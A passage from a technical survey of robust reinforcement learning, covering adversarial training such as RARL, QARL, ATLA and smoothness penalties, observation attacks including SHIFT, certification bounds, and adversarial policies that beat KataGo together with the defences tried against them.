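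QARL and RARL were compared on 15 control tasks with SAC, a standard algorithm that trains without an adversary. In a test against a newly trained adversary, QARL scored 4.2% above SAC and RARL scored 5.7% below it. In a test with altered masses and friction but no adversary, QARL scored 48.7% above SAC and RARL 10.1% above it. A variant that raised the adversary's maximum force on a similar schedule, instead of its rationality, did worse than SAC in both tests.

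Ma and colleagues gave the adversary a partly cooperative reward, $r_2 = -r_1 + r_c$, where $r_1$ is the protagonist's reward and $r_c$ is a bonus for keeping the disturbance below its maximum. Early in training, almost any disturbance upsets the car, so the adversary earns the most by pushing gently and collecting the bonus. Later, gentle pushes stop working, and the adversary has to give up some of the bonus to upset the car. The designer has to choose the size of the bonus, and Ma and colleagues did so by trying several values. They also tried training each player against the average of its opponent's past behavior, which is called fictitious self-play. (In the $xy$ game, the average position over one circuit is close to the equilibrium, even though no single position is.) *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) reports that fictitious self-play with the partly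 cooperative adversary performed best in their comparison.

In the study by Wu and colleagues, the adversary earns less when the protagonist is already in danger, for example when the walker's torso is low. That requires a designer who can say which states are dangerous. Their method, RACER, builds on QARL and also discourages the two critics that SAC uses from drifting apart. SAC always trusts the lower of the two estimates, so when attacks make the critics disagree, the protagonist becomes too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues tested each method with five random seeds against an adversary trained afresh on the finished policy:

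| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 498 ± 1 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498 ± 1 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 499 ± 0.3 |

The figures after each ± are standard deviations. RACER has the highest average on every task, but with five runs each, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. QARL's advantage over RARL, which looked clear across 15 tasks, mostly disappears here. QARL is noticeably ahead only on Cheetah-Run and slightly behind on two of the other tasks.

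### Keeping the task solvable

How hard an adversary should push may depend on where the agent is. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, an agent can recover from a strong disturbance, but the same disturbance on the bridge may make crossing impossible however long the agent trains. The agent should learn to take another route if there is one. Otherwise, the adversary has to weaken its disturbances on the bridge or the agent will learn nothing.

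The proposed rule limits the attack separately for each state and action. Let $Q_0$ be the best return achievable from there with no attack and $Q_w$ the best achievable under the worst attack. A permitted attack must leave at least

$$Q_w + \alpha\,(Q_0 - Q_w)$$

within reach of a policy that has adapted to it. (This $\alpha$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, unrelated to QARL's temperature.) If the task is worth 100 undisturbed and 20 at worst, $\alpha = 0.6$ means that a return of 68 must remain possible.

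$\alpha$ determines how cautious the agent becomes. On the building site, the short route is worth 9 normally and 5 at worst, and the strongest attacks the rule allows reduce its value to $5 + 4\alpha$. The robot therefore takes the long route, worth 8, only when $\alpha$ is below 0.75. In a small grid world with $\alpha = 0.3$, the agent reached a goal that it would not approach under ordinary robust value iteration.

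Nobody knows the best achievable returns in a large task, so the deep-learning version estimates them from a slightly out-of-date copy of the agent's own policy. A task may therefore look unsolvable only because this agent hasn't learned it yet. The experiments cover only false observations, on the half-cheetah with three seeds. Training with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 gave policies that coped with attacks of many strengths, whereas training at one fixed strength gave policies that did well mainly at that strength. Nobody has yet shown the same for pushes or changed dynamics.

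### When the adversary alters the agent's actions

An adversary can represent faults such as worn motors and imperfect controllers by changing the agent's action before it takes effect. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) defined a version in which, with a fixed probability at each step, the adversary takes over and performs the worst possible action. This game has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. A second version blends the agent's and adversary's actions at every step. For the takeover version, *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) later gave a learning algorithm that needs a number of samples of the lowest possible order.

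Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, study an action-adversarial MDP, in which the adversary adds a disturbance $\delta$ to the action and no component of $\delta$ may exceed a limit $\epsilon$. They do not train an adversary at all. Instead, they train a second critic that assumes the worst disturbance at every future step:

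$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\, Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a' + \delta)\right]$$

This resembles the robust Bellman equation, but the minimum is over changes to the next action. The algorithm approximates this minimum by following the critic's gradient for a few steps to find a harmful $\delta$. It then trains the policy on a weighted mix of the ordinary critic and the pessimistic one. When the two critics' gradients for the policy's parameters conflict, it removes the conflicting part of each.

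The table gives average returns for policies built on TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control. Each cell shows the return without disturbance, then the return under the strongest attack. For that attack, Nie and colleagues trained a new pessimistic critic against each finished policy.

| Training | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 alone | 5,548 / 719 | 3,953 / 740 | 3,155 / 621 | 9,745 / 2,941 |
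| TD3 with random action noise | 5,330 / 2,130 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,887 / 778 | 11,167 / 2,902 |
| Learned adversary (better of the two 2019 versions) | 705 / 56 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 2,865 / 806 | 1,461 / 676 |
| Pessimistic critic | 6,228 / 2,853 | 4,725 / 1,172 | 3,618 / 914 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

The pessimistic critic did best everywhere, and it did not reduce undisturbed return. Still, its policies lost between about half and three-quarters of that return under the strongest attack. Training against the learned adversary went badly on Ant and HalfCheetah, where the resulting policies did worse, even under attack, than policies trained without an adversary. Surprisingly, random noise, which takes almost no effort to add, provided most of the improvement on Ant and Walker2d under the strongest attack.

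### Varying the simulator at random

Domain randomisation applies the same idea to the whole simulator. At the start of each episode, the computer draws friction, mass and other settings at random from chosen ranges, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent in the resulting simulation. This takes little extra computation because there is no second network to train, and it avoids the instability that can arise when two networks train against each other.

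As Schott and colleagues point out, a randomised simulator keeps its settings fixed for the episode, whereas an adversary can change its attack at every step. A fixed setting is the better model for many real differences, such as a robot's load, which doesn't usually become heavier each time the robot lifts a foot. An adversary, like a rectangular set, could produce a headwind on every leg of a route, but a randomised simulator would draw one wind and keep it.

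The weakness of domain randomisation is that it goes back to optimising average performance. Suppose the simulator draws the robot's fall rate evenly between 0 and 3%. The long route is worth 8 and the short route is worth 8.5 on average, so the robot takes the short route, even though it is worth only 7 when the fall rate is 3%. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) notes more generally that a policy can perform worse under some settings to gain more under others. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) accepts averaging where engineers can check that the results carry over to the real system, but not where safety or regulation requires good performance in rare conditions that they can't test properly.

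In practice, randomisation often does well even by worst-case standards. *RRLS* (2024), a benchmark that varies physical settings in simulated robots, found that randomisation beat RARL on worst-case return except on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, all of which were used in the 2017 experiments. RARL's average return was lower than plain TD3's in most environments. M2TD3, the algorithm whose critic sees the simulator's settings, beat TD3 on both worst-case and average return, so RARL's poor results don't show that worst-case training fails in general.

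Randomisation can also be made harsher without a full adversary. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, draw settings more often when the current policy does badly under them, with a limit on how far the draws may drift from the original distribution. They combine this with a network that tilts the predicted next states towards bad outcomes, again within a limit. One test used a simulated quadrotor carrying a load on a cable. Training covered loads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m, and the test doubled both limits and the range of random forces:

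| Method | Crashes | Tracking error when it did not crash |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 cm |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 cm |
| EPOpt (trains on the worst fraction of random draws) | 16% | 13.9 cm |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 cm |
| Kim and Sreenath's method | 0% | 9.4 cm |

Policies trained with plain randomisation crashed about half as often as those trained with RARL. The last row shows no crashes, but Kim and Sreenath say the crash rates are based on 20 episodes, so the true rate could be as high as about 14%. Some rows may be based on more episodes, since 20 can't produce rates of 12% or 16%. The new method also needs more computation per training step than PPO.

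*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison so far. It put 17 robust algorithms, including RARL and domain randomisation, into one software library and tested them under 273 kinds of disturbance. Robust methods beat standard ones on average, but both got much worse as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well. For example, an engineer who expects friction to change can't safely choose a method just because it was designed for that.

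## Acting on observations that may be falsified

A falsified camera image does not change the building site, so it harms the robot only through the action the robot takes in response.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this problem its standard model, the state-adversarial MDP. It adds one thing to an ordinary MDP: a set $B(s)$ of readings that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is $s$. Usually $B(s)$ holds every reading whose numbers all lie within a small radius $\epsilon$ of the true ones. Each step then runs as follows:

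1. The world is in state $s$.
2. The adversary picks a reading $\hat{s}$ from $B(s)$.
3. The agent sees only $\hat{s}$ and draws an action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})$.
4. The world moves on from $s$, and the agent receives the reward for taking that action in $s$.

The worst-case value of a fixed policy satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

$$V_{\text{adv}}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\text{adv}}(s') \right]$$

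A robust MDP takes the minimum over transition probabilities, whereas here the minimum is over readings and the transition probabilities stay fixed. Training for one problem may not help with the other. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied a cooking game in which an attacker actually adds an onion or dish to a counter before play starts. They concluded that existing robust methods, including those built for false observations, may not suit that case.

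### Why memory helps

Suppose a robot meets two kinds of junction alternately, whichever way it turns. It earns a point for going left at one kind and right at the other. An adversary can make either kind look like the other, so a robot that relies on its camera can be made to go the wrong way every time and earn nothing. It would be right half the time if it chose at random. If the robot knows which kind of junction came first, it can ignore the camera, count junctions and earn a point at every one.

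Without memory, the robot also has no single best policy. If later rewards count for less, the best rule is "always go left" for a robot that starts at a left-hand junction and "always go right" for one that starts at a right-hand junction. An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best from every state, but Zhang and colleagues proved that a state-adversarial MDP may have none among the policies that depend only on the current reading.

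A year later, the same group explained the role of memory in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). They showed that an agent facing a fixed observation adversary must solve a partially observable MDP, in which the current reading doesn't reveal the state and earlier readings carry useful information. (A fixed RARL adversary leaves the protagonist with an ordinary MDP.) They demonstrated this in a small grid world where the adversary could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell. The agent used an exact table of values instead of a neural network, yet the adversary repeatedly steered it into a trap. A controller with eight memory states got almost the full reward against the same adversary. Smoothing a network therefore can't remove every weakness, because some come from the policy itself.

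### Penalising sudden changes of action

If a false reading barely changes what the agent does, it can't do much damage. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a bound in 2020:

$$\max_s \left[ V(s) - V_{\text{adv}}(s) \right] \le C \, \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

The left side is the most value that the adversary can take away. On the right, $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities under the true reading and under the false one. The 2020 paper gave the constant as $C = 2\left[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right]\max|r|$. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) points out that this is slightly too small. The corrected constant is $2\max|r|/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 1% larger at a discount factor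 of 0.99.

The constant is very large either way. With rewards between minus 1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it comes to 20,000, while no two returns can differ by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if every permitted false reading moves less than 1% of the action probability, which makes it more useful as a reason to train for smoothness than as a guarantee.

The training method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

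$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

KL divergence replaces total variation because it is easier to compute and because a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance. The weight $\kappa$ sets how much smoothness matters. To find the worst $\hat{s}$, the algorithm can follow the gradient from a slightly randomised starting point, since the gradient at the true reading is zero. It can instead use convex relaxation, which replaces the nonlinear parts of the network with linear bounds to compute a range that must contain the output for every reading in $B(s)$.

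On a simulated humanoid, ordinary PPO scored 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. PPO with the penalty scored 6,624 and 6,074. Attacking the observations during half of training, instead of using the penalty, produced a humanoid that scored only 234 even without an attack. In the Atari game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered an ordinary agent's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. An agent with the penalty still scored 21.

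### Training against a learned observer's enemy

An observation adversary can learn against a frozen agent, as RARL's adversary does, but it supplies false readings instead of pushes. It needs no access to the agent's network and is much stronger than earlier attacks. On the four-legged Ant task, ordinary PPO scored 5,687 when undisturbed, 5,261 under random noise and 268 under the strongest earlier attack. The learned adversary reduced the score to −872.

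ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), from the 2021 paper, trains this adversary and the agent in turn. One version gives the agent an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step. The table shows return without attack, then the lowest return under six types of attack. For each entry, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

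| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
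| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Memory did little for agents trained without an adversary, but it improved ATLA on all four tasks. According to the paper's text, ATLA without memory beat the smoothness penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but the paper's own figures show the opposite. Combining ATLA with the penalty gave the most robust agents on all four tasks. The penalty alone cut undisturbed return on HalfCheetah by about half, and the combination avoided most of that loss.

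The true state is available in a simulator, so training can use it even though the deployed agent can't. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the agent acts on falsified observations during training but computes its learning targets from the true states. In ATLA, by contrast, training the agent on true states instead of falsified ones made the results worse.

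Andam and colleagues later ran harsher tests, attacking each method on each task with 2,328 separately configured learned attackers. This took about 1,382 processor-hours per method and task. On Walker2d, the attacks cut the score of the policy trained with the plain smoothness penalty from 6,129 to 401. The 2021 policy had scored 2,908 in the earlier tests, but it was a different policy, so the extra attackers may not explain the whole gap.

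Choosing $\kappa$ is part of the trouble, and engineers usually find it by trial and error and then leave it fixed. Andam and colleagues instead set the largest loss they would accept under attack, as a share of ordinary return, and let the algorithm raise $\kappa$ whenever its estimate of the loss exceeded that limit. Under attack, this kept 3,866 of an ordinary return of 5,763 on Walker2d and 4,802 of 4,983 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, its return was slightly lower than the plain penalty's under attack (1,074 against 1,129) and much lower without an attack.

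### Certificates

A policy that withstands 2,328 attackers may still fail against another. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated radius can succeed.

Take an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value. In some state the best action is worth 5.0 and the runner-up 4.4, a lead of 0.6. Suppose that neither estimate can change by more than 2 per unit of perturbation. A perturbation of size $r$ can then lower the first value by at most $2r$ and raise the second by at most $2r$, so the lead shrinks by at most $4r$. The choice can't change as long as

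$$0.6 - 4r > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad r < 0.15$$

In general, the certified radius is the lead divided by twice the maximum rate of change. A perturbation of 0.2 might not change the choice, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that.

Proving the "at most 2" is the hard part. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes two earlier approaches. CARRL (2020) passes the whole range of possible readings through the network layer by layer to get a lower limit on each action's value, then takes the action with the highest lower limit. CROP (2022) averages the value estimates over random noise added to the reading. This average can't change abruptly, so the gap between the top two actions' values gives a radius within which the top action stays the same.

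An agent can withstand an attack even when its actions can't be certified. One of the 2020 Pong agents, trained with a gradient search for the worst observation, kept its perfect score under attack, but convex relaxation could not certify any of its actions. Certifying an action also doesn't show that the action was good.

Other certificates cover the return of a whole episode. If the agent adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to its reading, an attacker who shifts that reading by up to $\epsilon$ changes the distribution of what the agent sees by a total variation distance of at most

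$$2\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a shift as large as the noise, this is 0.38. If returns always lie between 0 and 100, shifting one reading by that much can cost at most 38 points on average. A shift one-tenth as large can cost at most 4. More noise gives a stronger guarantee, but the agent also sees less clearly.

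Li and colleagues extended these certificates to agents that dislike risk. They score a random return $X$ by

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta X}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[X]$$

with $\beta$ below zero, so that variance counts against a policy. On the building site, $\beta = -0.02$ makes the short route worth 6.9 instead of 9.0, and the robot takes the long one.

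They trained agents with different values of $\beta$ on a lunar lander, a pole-balancing task and a machine-maintenance problem. Moderate risk aversion generally raised the certified lower bound, even when the bound was on the ordinary average return, and the gain was clearest for large perturbations. In the lunar lander, the bound improved as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. The maintenance problem suggests why moderate risk aversion helps. A cautious agent repairs the machine early, so a slightly wrong reading of its condition is less likely to change the decision, but an agent that is too cautious wastes money on repairs.

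These guarantees have a narrow scope. The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. The radius also limits the total change over the whole episode, whereas the limit in a state-adversarial MDP applies to each step separately. An attacker who shifted each of 1,000 readings by 0.05 would make a total change of about 1.6 in Euclidean distance, and the lunar-lander certificates cover totals only up to 1.

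### What pruning guarantees

Pruning a network (removing some of its weights) can also tighten a certificate. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) multiply the sizes of the weight matrices in a policy's layers to bound how fast its output can change with its input. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of those sizes, so it can't loosen the bound on the value lost under attack. Their formula includes the constant that Andam and colleagues corrected, but the correction scales the bounds before and after pruning by the same factor, so the result still holds.

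The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Pruning every weight would bring the bound to zero, but the agent would be useless because its network would ignore its observations. The theorem also applies to a fixed set of weights, and further training can make the remaining ones larger. In the experiments, robustness on Walker2d rose at first and then collapsed once pruning passed 50%. The best balance between ordinary and attacked performance came at roughly 30–50% pruning on Hopper and Walker2d and 50–70% on HalfCheetah. At those levels, return under attack was 1.1 to 1.6 times that of unpruned networks trained with the smoothness penalty. The gains were weaker and less consistent against attacks guided by the agent's own value estimates.

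### Images that change their meaning

Every radius so far measures how much the numbers in an observation change. For a camera, that is a poor measure of how much the content of the picture changes. An attacker can add visible noise to an entire street scene and leave every pedestrian in place, while erasing one distant pedestrian from the image changes few pixels and may cause a crash.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, built SHIFT, an attack that changes the content of the images an agent sees. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, learns from normal play to produce a plausible next frame. During the attack, the victim's value estimates steer the model towards frames that lead to bad actions, and a second network keeps the frames realistic. One version, SHIFT-O, starts from what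 really happened and edits the scene, for example by deleting a pedestrian. Another, SHIFT-I, continues from the false frames it has already shown, so the frames may show a driving agent that it has passed a crossing it hasn't yet reached.

The table gives average scores when the attack runs at every step. Without an attack, plain DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm, scores 34.1 in the Atari game Freeway and 40.3 in the AirSim driving simulator.

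| Agent | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| DQN with smoothness penalty | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN (estimates worst-case value) | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN (limits the largest value error) | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN (diffusion denoiser with a pessimistic policy) | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
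| DMBP (diffusion denoiser) | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

The denoisers try to reconstruct the true image from recent frames. They work well against bounded noise. In Freeway, DP-DQN still scored between 28.5 and 30.8 under seven such attacks. They are much less effective against a false image that is consistent with recent frames. These attacks don't contradict the certificates, because the edited images lie outside the certified radius.

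SHIFT is hard to carry out because the attacker needs the victim's policy, details of its defences, the true state at every step and a diffusion model trained for that environment. A good detector might also flag SHIFT-O's deletions, because the deleted objects vanish abruptly. SHIFT-I's false observations are consistent with one another but drift away from the true state, so a single genuine observation can expose them. A second sensor that the attacker can't reach is therefore better protection than a smoother policy.

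### Korkmaz's critique

Ezgi Korkmaz argues that the field has been training for the wrong kind of robustness. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe* (2024), Korkmaz reported that attackers could defeat adversarially trained agents without access to the network. These agents also held up less well than standard agents under "natural" attacks and generalised less well. Korkmaz's *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise found that certified adversarial training limits generalisation. It also cites earlier work in which agents trained on different tasks shared similar harmful directions of perturbation, which may explain why attackers don't need access to the victim's network.

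The alternative attacks Korkmaz proposed are simple changes to the whole image, such as a small rotation or shift. A loose camera mount could produce either. In tests by Sun and colleagues, rotating the image by one degree lowered DP-DQN's score in Freeway to 27.2, and a small shift lowered it to 26.8. Both did slightly more damage than any of the bounded-noise attacks, even though neither was computed to exploit the agent.

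Defenders never promised to resist rotations. A one-degree rotation can change pixels near sharp edges by far more than 1/255, so failure under rotation doesn't contradict a certificate for that radius. But this doesn't refute the criticism that adversarial training makes agents *worse* than standard ones outside the radius.

The SHIFT results test that charge indirectly, and they are mixed. In Freeway, the agent with the smoothness penalty did much better than plain DQN under both versions of the attack. In AirSim it did worse under both, as did WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN. Sun and colleagues' main results include an undisturbed score only for plain DQN, so the defended agents may have driven worse even without an attack. Still, a defence against small perturbations doesn't reliably protect against large ones.

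The smoothness penalty raised the humanoid's undisturbed return by a quarter but halved HalfCheetah's. The humanoid was tested in the same environment it was trained in, so its gain is little evidence that the penalty helps agents generalise to new ones. All these defences protect reward, which does not by itself make an agent safe, because a false observation can also push the agent past a limit on harm.

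The best reply may be that the state-adversarial MDP doesn't require a small radius. $B(s)$ can be any set of readings, so engineers could add rotations, shifts and changes of lighting to it and train against those too. But it's much harder to write down a set that includes every picture with a pedestrian missing.

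## Facing opponents that share the environment

An opponent in a game, or another driver at a junction, can only make moves that the rules allow; it cannot push the robot's torso or alter its camera image. A policy trained to beat one particular agent with such moves is called an adversarial policy, and the contorted blocker that beat the humanoid runner was an early example. Certificates for small changes to an observation don't help here, because an opponent can change the whole scene by moving around in view.

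### Best responses and exploitability

Suppose one player's policy $\pi$ is fixed. A best response is a policy that earns the opponent the highest possible expected payoff against $\pi$. Two policies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. This payoff, $v$, is the value of the game to the opponent. Exploitability measures how much more than $v$ the best opponent can win:

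$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\nu} u(\nu, \pi) - v$$

Here $u(\nu, \pi)$ is the opponent's expected payoff from playing $\nu$ against $\pi$.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, $v$ is 0. If a player picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, they lose an average of 0.25 points a round to an opponent who always picks paper, so their exploitability is 0.25. Picking each option a third of the time reduces exploitability to zero. A player who always picks rock wins every round against someone who always picks scissors but has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, so a perfect record against some opponents does not limit exploitability.

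Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in some small games, but Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, too many for an exact calculation. In large games, they train an attacker against the fixed policy and measure how much it wins. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker may exist.

### What self-play promises

In self-play, an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. The method has produced programs that beat world champions at Go and the video game Dota 2. It also seems like a natural way to make an agent robust, because when a copy exploits a weakness, the agent loses games and learns to fix it. If neither side can improve further, the policy is an equilibrium and its exploitability is zero. Idealised versions of self-play, in which each player finds exact best responses, provably converge to an equilibrium.

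In practice, self-play may never reach the best policy. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that learns to beat its latest copy cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Czempin and Gleave (2022) add in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that learning can stop at a local optimum, or the network may be unable to represent the best policy. Self-play also covers only part of the game. If neither copy ever enters a certain kind of position, neither learns to handle it, but an attacker can steer play there.

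It was unclear whether these problems would affect very strong agents. The humanoid runner was far from expert, and a 2020 paper had argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, meaning if A beats B and B beats C, A usually beats C. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

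### The attack on KataGo

KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. A tree search then explores possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The network learns in training to predict the moves that the search ranks highly. More visits make KataGo stronger, so each visit count amounts to a different policy with its own exploitability.

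The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Wang and colleagues trained it by a method they call victim-play:

1. Freeze KataGo and give the attacker's network random weights.
2. Play games between the two.
3. Train the attacker only on its own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo.
4. When the attacker wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or let KataGo search more. Then return to step 2.

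The attacker also searches before it moves. In ordinary self-play, a program can use its own network to predict the other side's replies, because the other side is a copy. Here the opponent is a different program, so the attacker's search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The version that needs the least computation takes those replies directly from the network, as if KataGo did no search. A more accurate version simulates KataGo's whole search at every step, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's search budget. For the final attacker, the simpler version worked so well that the more accurate one brought no improvement in tests with up to 128 KataGo visits.

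The first successful attacker exploited how Go games end and are scored. A game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo was trained on, an area doesn't count as territory if it still contains enemy stones. The attacker left a few stray stones in KataGo's large area and kept a small corner for itself. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too and won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did no search, and training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

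Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They repeated victim-play against it and got a different attack. A player captures a group of stones in Go by filling all the empty points next to it, which are called its liberties. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, and then captured the ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attack also worked without the patch:

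| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take turns going first, the value of the game is 0, so a 97.3% win rate means an exploitability of at least 0.946 out of a possible 1. More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

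Training this attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, according to Wang and colleagues. A later study gives a higher figure for KataGo's training computation, which lowers the share to 10%.

The attacker beats KataGo, but it is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Since KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs, these results form a cycle, so strong play had not removed cycles of this kind.

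The attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against. Humans had far more success using its strategy. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make a professional almost certain to win. Other players used the same strategy to beat several other leading programs.

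### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a defence should be easier to build in Go than in most domains, because the programs are already far better than humans on average, the attacker has few legal moves, and one attack was already known. Novices can learn to counter that attack, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is captured. Tseng and colleagues wanted a program that didn't make mistakes a human could easily correct, and that an attacker trained with little compute couldn't reliably beat.

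The first defence was to train on known attack positions. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with the ring attack already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained it further against a version of KataGo from May 2023, and the attacker then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000. Tseng and colleagues trained more attackers against versions from December 2023 and May 2024.

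Their second defence was an arms race, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to maintain its ordinary play. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker at 256 visits. They tested the final defender against the attacker from the last round and two attackers from outside the arms race.

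Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues instead used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained a new program by self-play. It won two of three games against professionals. Their project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes its strength as "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits.

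Newly trained attackers beat all three:

| Defence | New attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
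| Known positions, May 2024 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the arms race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Same attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
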